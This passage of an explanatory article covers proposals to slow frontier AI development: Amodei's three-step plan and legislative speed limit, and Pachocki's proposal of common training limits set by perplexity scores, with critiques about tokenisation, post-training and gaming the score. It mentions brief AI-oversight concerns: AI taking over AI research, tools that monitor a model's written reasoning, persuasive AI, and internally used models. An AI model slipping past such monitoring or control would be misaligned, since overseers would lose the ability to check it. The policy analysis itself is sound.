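2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify compliance.

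*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation in November. They include a speed limit meant to prevent AI from taking over AI research completely. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Slower growth would make delays less disruptive. If capability doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, it would jump by a factor of about 2.4 after a nine-month wait, instead of 5.7. But slower growth could make existing leads last longer. Suppose a holder is six months ahead and its model has about 3.2 times the horizon of its rival's. If both companies then progress at half speed, the rival will need twelve months instead of six to reach the holder's current level.

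A common ceiling would instead shrink the lead, because the leading company would have to stop when it reached the ceiling and its rivals would catch up. Pachocki suggested limits of this kind in November. In September, he had told readers he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

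Pachocki proposes *perplexity* as the measure, which reflects how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, a word or part of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's log-perplexity of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent, GPT-4's score of 0.91 to about 40 percent, and a score of 0.8 to about 45 percent.

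OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8, and advanced skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared at about that level. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50 percent, but does not know what they will be. He wants companies to stop at agreed scores until they reach specific safety milestones, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, called perplexity a natural measure for such limits.

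One objection is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the values of −log(*p*) add up to 120 for each. If one company divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, the first model scores 0.80, while the second scores 0.60 and appears far past the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that an unadjusted limit would be stricter for Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word, than for OpenAI. OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy, and dividing by the number of words or characters would indeed remove most of this problem.

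Accounting for everything that companies do to a model after its main training is harder. Mint's *Explained* notes that Pachocki himself listed this as a weakness, because step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz found little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Such a limit would also be a poor safeguard against persuasive AI, since later training seems to affect persuasiveness more than scale does.

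The proposal also leaves practical questions open. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit or date, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he did not say who would verify that companies had met the milestone. Zach Stein-Perlman, a reader of Davidmanheim's post, thought a company could easily make its score worse without losing useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotaging the score would be easy, but thought most other measures were even easier to game.

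Amodei's plan faces more political opposition. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him admitting that laws take time while AI advances quickly, which is why he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Some critics saw the first essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others thought only a complete stop would be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic pushes rivals to go faster by competing for first place. Amodei acknowledges this tension, but thinks a leading company has more power to raise the industry's safety standards.

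A slowdown could also apply only to public releases. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue at the same speed, with companies withholding new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The public would then see fewer releases but larger jumps in ability, and the companies' staff would have an even greater advantage over everyone else. Rules that apply only at release could encourage this. Lawfare warned that such rules fail to address some of the most serious future risks, which may come from models that companies use only internally.

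Even a genuine limit on training could end in a jump. Stein-Perlman pointed out that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. A company that spent a year at the limit could use all of that year's new methods in the first model it trained afterwards. He preferred limits on computing power, which would also slow the research.
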